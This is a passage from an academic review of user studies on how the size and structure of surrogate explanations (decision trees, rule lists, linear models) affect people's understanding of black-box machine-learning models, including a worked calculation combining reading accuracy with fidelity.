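If the 33 people were split evenly, each group gave 55 answers, and the first two rows differ by about three answers. Reliably telling 95% from 90% would take around 430 independent answers per group. The differences in time are much larger, but they can't be attributed to size alone, because Lakkaraju and colleagues do not give the sizes of the surrogates people saw and the methods differ in other ways too. Organising the rules around the question halved the time, and no one has shown that a smaller budget does the same.

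### Noticing the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would catch a bad prediction. The two-feature model valued a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. It would have valued the same apartment with one bathroom at about $0.8 million. The extra bathrooms add far too much for such a small apartment, and people who noticed this should have given a much lower price.

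In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who saw only the output. The number of features had no significant effect in the first experiment (p = 0.29) and at most a weak one in the second (p = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple tests). The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model, and seeing its coefficients still made people worse at correcting mistakes. Two coefficients are close to the smallest possible explanation, so shrinking the model further would hardly help.

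Seeing the coefficients was no longer a disadvantage when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It was also not a disadvantage in the third experiment, where people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. Other kinds of explanation may also mislead people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study of over 1,500 people in which explanations made them more likely to accept a model's recommendations, including wrong ones.

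Still, the researchers had designed the odd apartments by reading the coefficients, which showed them that the model would overvalue bathrooms. The physician who read the diabetes tree had a similar advantage. A readable model may help someone search for general faults, even if it distracts someone judging one case. None of these experiments tested whether a smaller model makes that search more successful.

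### Ratings of clarity

People rate shorter explanations as easier. Lage and colleagues asked participants for a rating from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard) after each question. Eight more lines raised the rating by 0.4 points, and asking what would change the output raised it by a full point. The number of lines had a highly significant effect on ratings in both versions, but no significant effect on accuracy. Ratings therefore seem to measure effort more than understanding. Lage and colleagues add that participants received a fixed payment, which gave them a financial reason to dislike anything slow.

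*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) uses ratings of this kind for explanations of meeting schedules. One group of 65 people compared an explanation based on two people's preferences with one based on three, and said which was easier to understand and which they would give to others. These answers can help someone design an interface, but they can't show whether anyone understood the schedule better.

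People's confidence in a model can also differ from how closely they follow its predictions. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

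### The argument for longer explanations

Freitas (2014), in a position paper on comprehensible classifiers, and Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) reject the idea that a shorter model is always more comprehensible or more plausible. Comprehensibility and plausibility are different properties. A reader can easily apply the rule "refuse anyone whose customer number is even" but will not believe that a sensible lender uses it. The rule "refuse anyone with a low income, high debts and a recent missed payment" takes longer to apply but is much easier to believe.

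Some evidence suggests that larger explanations can be easier to understand. Lage and colleagues cite two earlier papers that found larger models sometimes more interpretable, and a study of a recommendation system in which complete explanations helped people form accurate ideas of how the system worked. They also cite Huysmans and colleagues (2011), who compared decision tables, trees and rules for credit scoring and found that people preferred the tables and answered questions more accurately with them. A decision table is often longer than an equivalent tree because it gives each combination of conditions its own entry. But Lage and colleagues also cite a study using games in which people preferred trees to tables, so the best form may depend on the task.

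Compressing an explanation can make it slower to use. Lage and colleagues compared rules that spelled out a recurring condition each time with rules that gave it a name and then used the name. In an example from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier paper from the same project, an alien that is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy". Naming the conditions kept the rules shorter, but people took 8 to 13 seconds longer than when the rules spelled them out. Each additional concept, named or not, added about six seconds, as did five or six extra lines.

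This matters when replacing a large tree with a small one in a richer explanation language. For example, the equality test that shrinks the bank's tree gives readers another concept to learn. "Windy" is an unusually unhelpful name, and a familiar concept such as "behind on payments" would probably be easier to understand. Lage and colleagues cite one study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

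Plausibility is a more doubtful aim for a surrogate, because an odd rule that f follows is better than a believable one that it doesn't. Someone who preferred plausible rules might have removed the diabetes tree's branch on nail infections, which was its most useful finding.

### Total size or the length of one path

The number of leaves is a poor measure of how much work it takes to explain one decision. Trees with 16 leaves all fit the same size budget, but they can require different numbers of tests. In a balanced tree, every applicant goes through four tests. In a tree built like a rule list, where each test sends one group straight to a leaf, some applicants go through 15, and the average is 8.4 if applicants are spread evenly over the leaves. The average falls to about two if each test sends half of the remaining applicants to a leaf.

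A reader who wants to predict one output has to follow only one path through the tree, so the length of that path should matter most. To find out whether the tree ever uses age, the reader has to look through all 15 tests, whatever the tree's shape. A good limit therefore depends on the reader's question, and an explainer could limit the average path length and the total size separately.

The experiments fit this distinction but don't test it cleanly. In the study by Lage and colleagues, an extra line slowed people by about a second, while an extra term in the conclusions slowed them by 1.6 to 2.4 seconds. The researchers had noticed that people could scan the conditions quickly to find the relevant line but had to read its conclusion in full. But the extra term appeared in every line, so it also increased the total size.

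The rule list in the study by Bastani and colleagues shows that a short model can be hard to follow. A rule near the bottom applies only if none of the earlier ones do. For patients on arthritis medication, only the first three lines of the list mattered, and 65% of the students worked this out, while 91% correctly answered the corresponding question about the larger tree. The tree separates groups of patients into branches, which may make it easier to see what applies to each group. The two surrogates also differed in content, so the gap can't be attributed to structure alone.

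To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary path length while holding the number of leaves fixed, then do the reverse. None of these studies did this. Lage and colleagues say it is unclear whether explainers should first reduce the number of nodes or shorten the average path.

### No experiment identifies a best size

The four main studies compared these sizes, and marked the answers against different things:

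| Study | People analysed | What they read | Sizes compared | Answers marked against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lage and colleagues, size experiments | 128 | invented rules | 2, 5 and 10 lines | the rules |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first two experiments | about 1,600 | a linear model, with or without coefficients | 2 and 8 features | the model itself, for prediction |
| Bastani and colleagues | 46 | surrogates of a forest and a controller | trees with 31 and 15 nodes, against smaller rule models | the surrogate |
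| Lakkaraju and colleagues | 44 | surrogates of a neural network | not given | the surrogate |

None of these comparisons supports a cap of 16 leaves or 20 rules. Lage and colleagues tested at most ten lines, half the number of rules that MUSE allows, and found no significant loss of accuracy. They also estimated the same effect for each added line, so a sudden increase in difficulty between five and ten lines would appear as a steady increase over the whole range. Bastani and colleagues did not show anyone trees of two different sizes for the same model.

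Miller's 1956 paper on how many items people can hold in working memory gives a reason to expect some limit on a surrogate's size, but its familiar figure of seven does not convert into a number of leaves. A reader can look back at a printed tree and does not have to remember it all. Lage and colleagues also point out that one item in memory can be a complex unit, as when nine letters become three well-known abbreviations.

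The right size limit would depend on the reader. Most of these participants were online workers or students who saw an explanation for a few minutes. A loan officer who uses the same tree every day might learn 30 leaves without much trouble, while a refused applicant who sees it once might struggle with ten.

### Correct beliefs about the black box

A person can understand a surrogate perfectly and still be wrong about f. In their example question, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether a reader can be "absolutely sure" that a patient is healthy, and they scored the answers by the surrogate's logic. The surrogates disagreed with the network on some patients, so an answer scored as correct could be false of the network for those patients.

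Bastani and colleagues came closest to measuring beliefs about f. After the study, they checked whether the correct answers for each surrogate were also true of the black box. For the diabetes forest, they could check four of the five questions. All four of the tree's answers were true of the forest, but only three of the rule list's were, so a student who read the list correctly would have learned something false about the forest. For the pole-balancing controller, every answer held for both surrogates. They checked only the answer key, not each student's beliefs, and one mismatch in four questions is weak evidence that the tree was better.

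The other two studies could not measure this. Lage and colleagues invented their rules, so the rules did not approximate any black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the coefficients of the model itself, so fidelity was perfect.

With two classes, a simple calculation shows how reading accuracy and fidelity combine. Let c be the chance that a person correctly works out the surrogate's output, and F the surrogate's fidelity. If reading errors are unrelated to the surrogate's errors, the chance of being right about f is

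c × F + (1 − c) × (1 − F).

The second term covers cases in which the person misreads a wrong surrogate and so happens to be right. Suppose people read a small surrogate correctly 98% of the time and its fidelity is 80%. They are then right about f 79% of the time. If they read a larger surrogate with 95% fidelity correctly only 90% of the time, they are right about f 86% of the time. The larger surrogate gives them more accurate beliefs about f as long as they read it correctly more than 82% of the time.

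When extra leaves add little fidelity, a small increase in misreading can cancel the gain. On the census data, raising the limit from eight leaves to 32 increased fidelity only from 92.1% to 94.8%. If people read the smaller tree correctly 98% of the time, they would have to read the larger one correctly at least 95% of the time to predict XGBoost's outputs more accurately. To test whether they can, an experimenter would have to show people both trees and compare their predictions with XGBoost's outputs.
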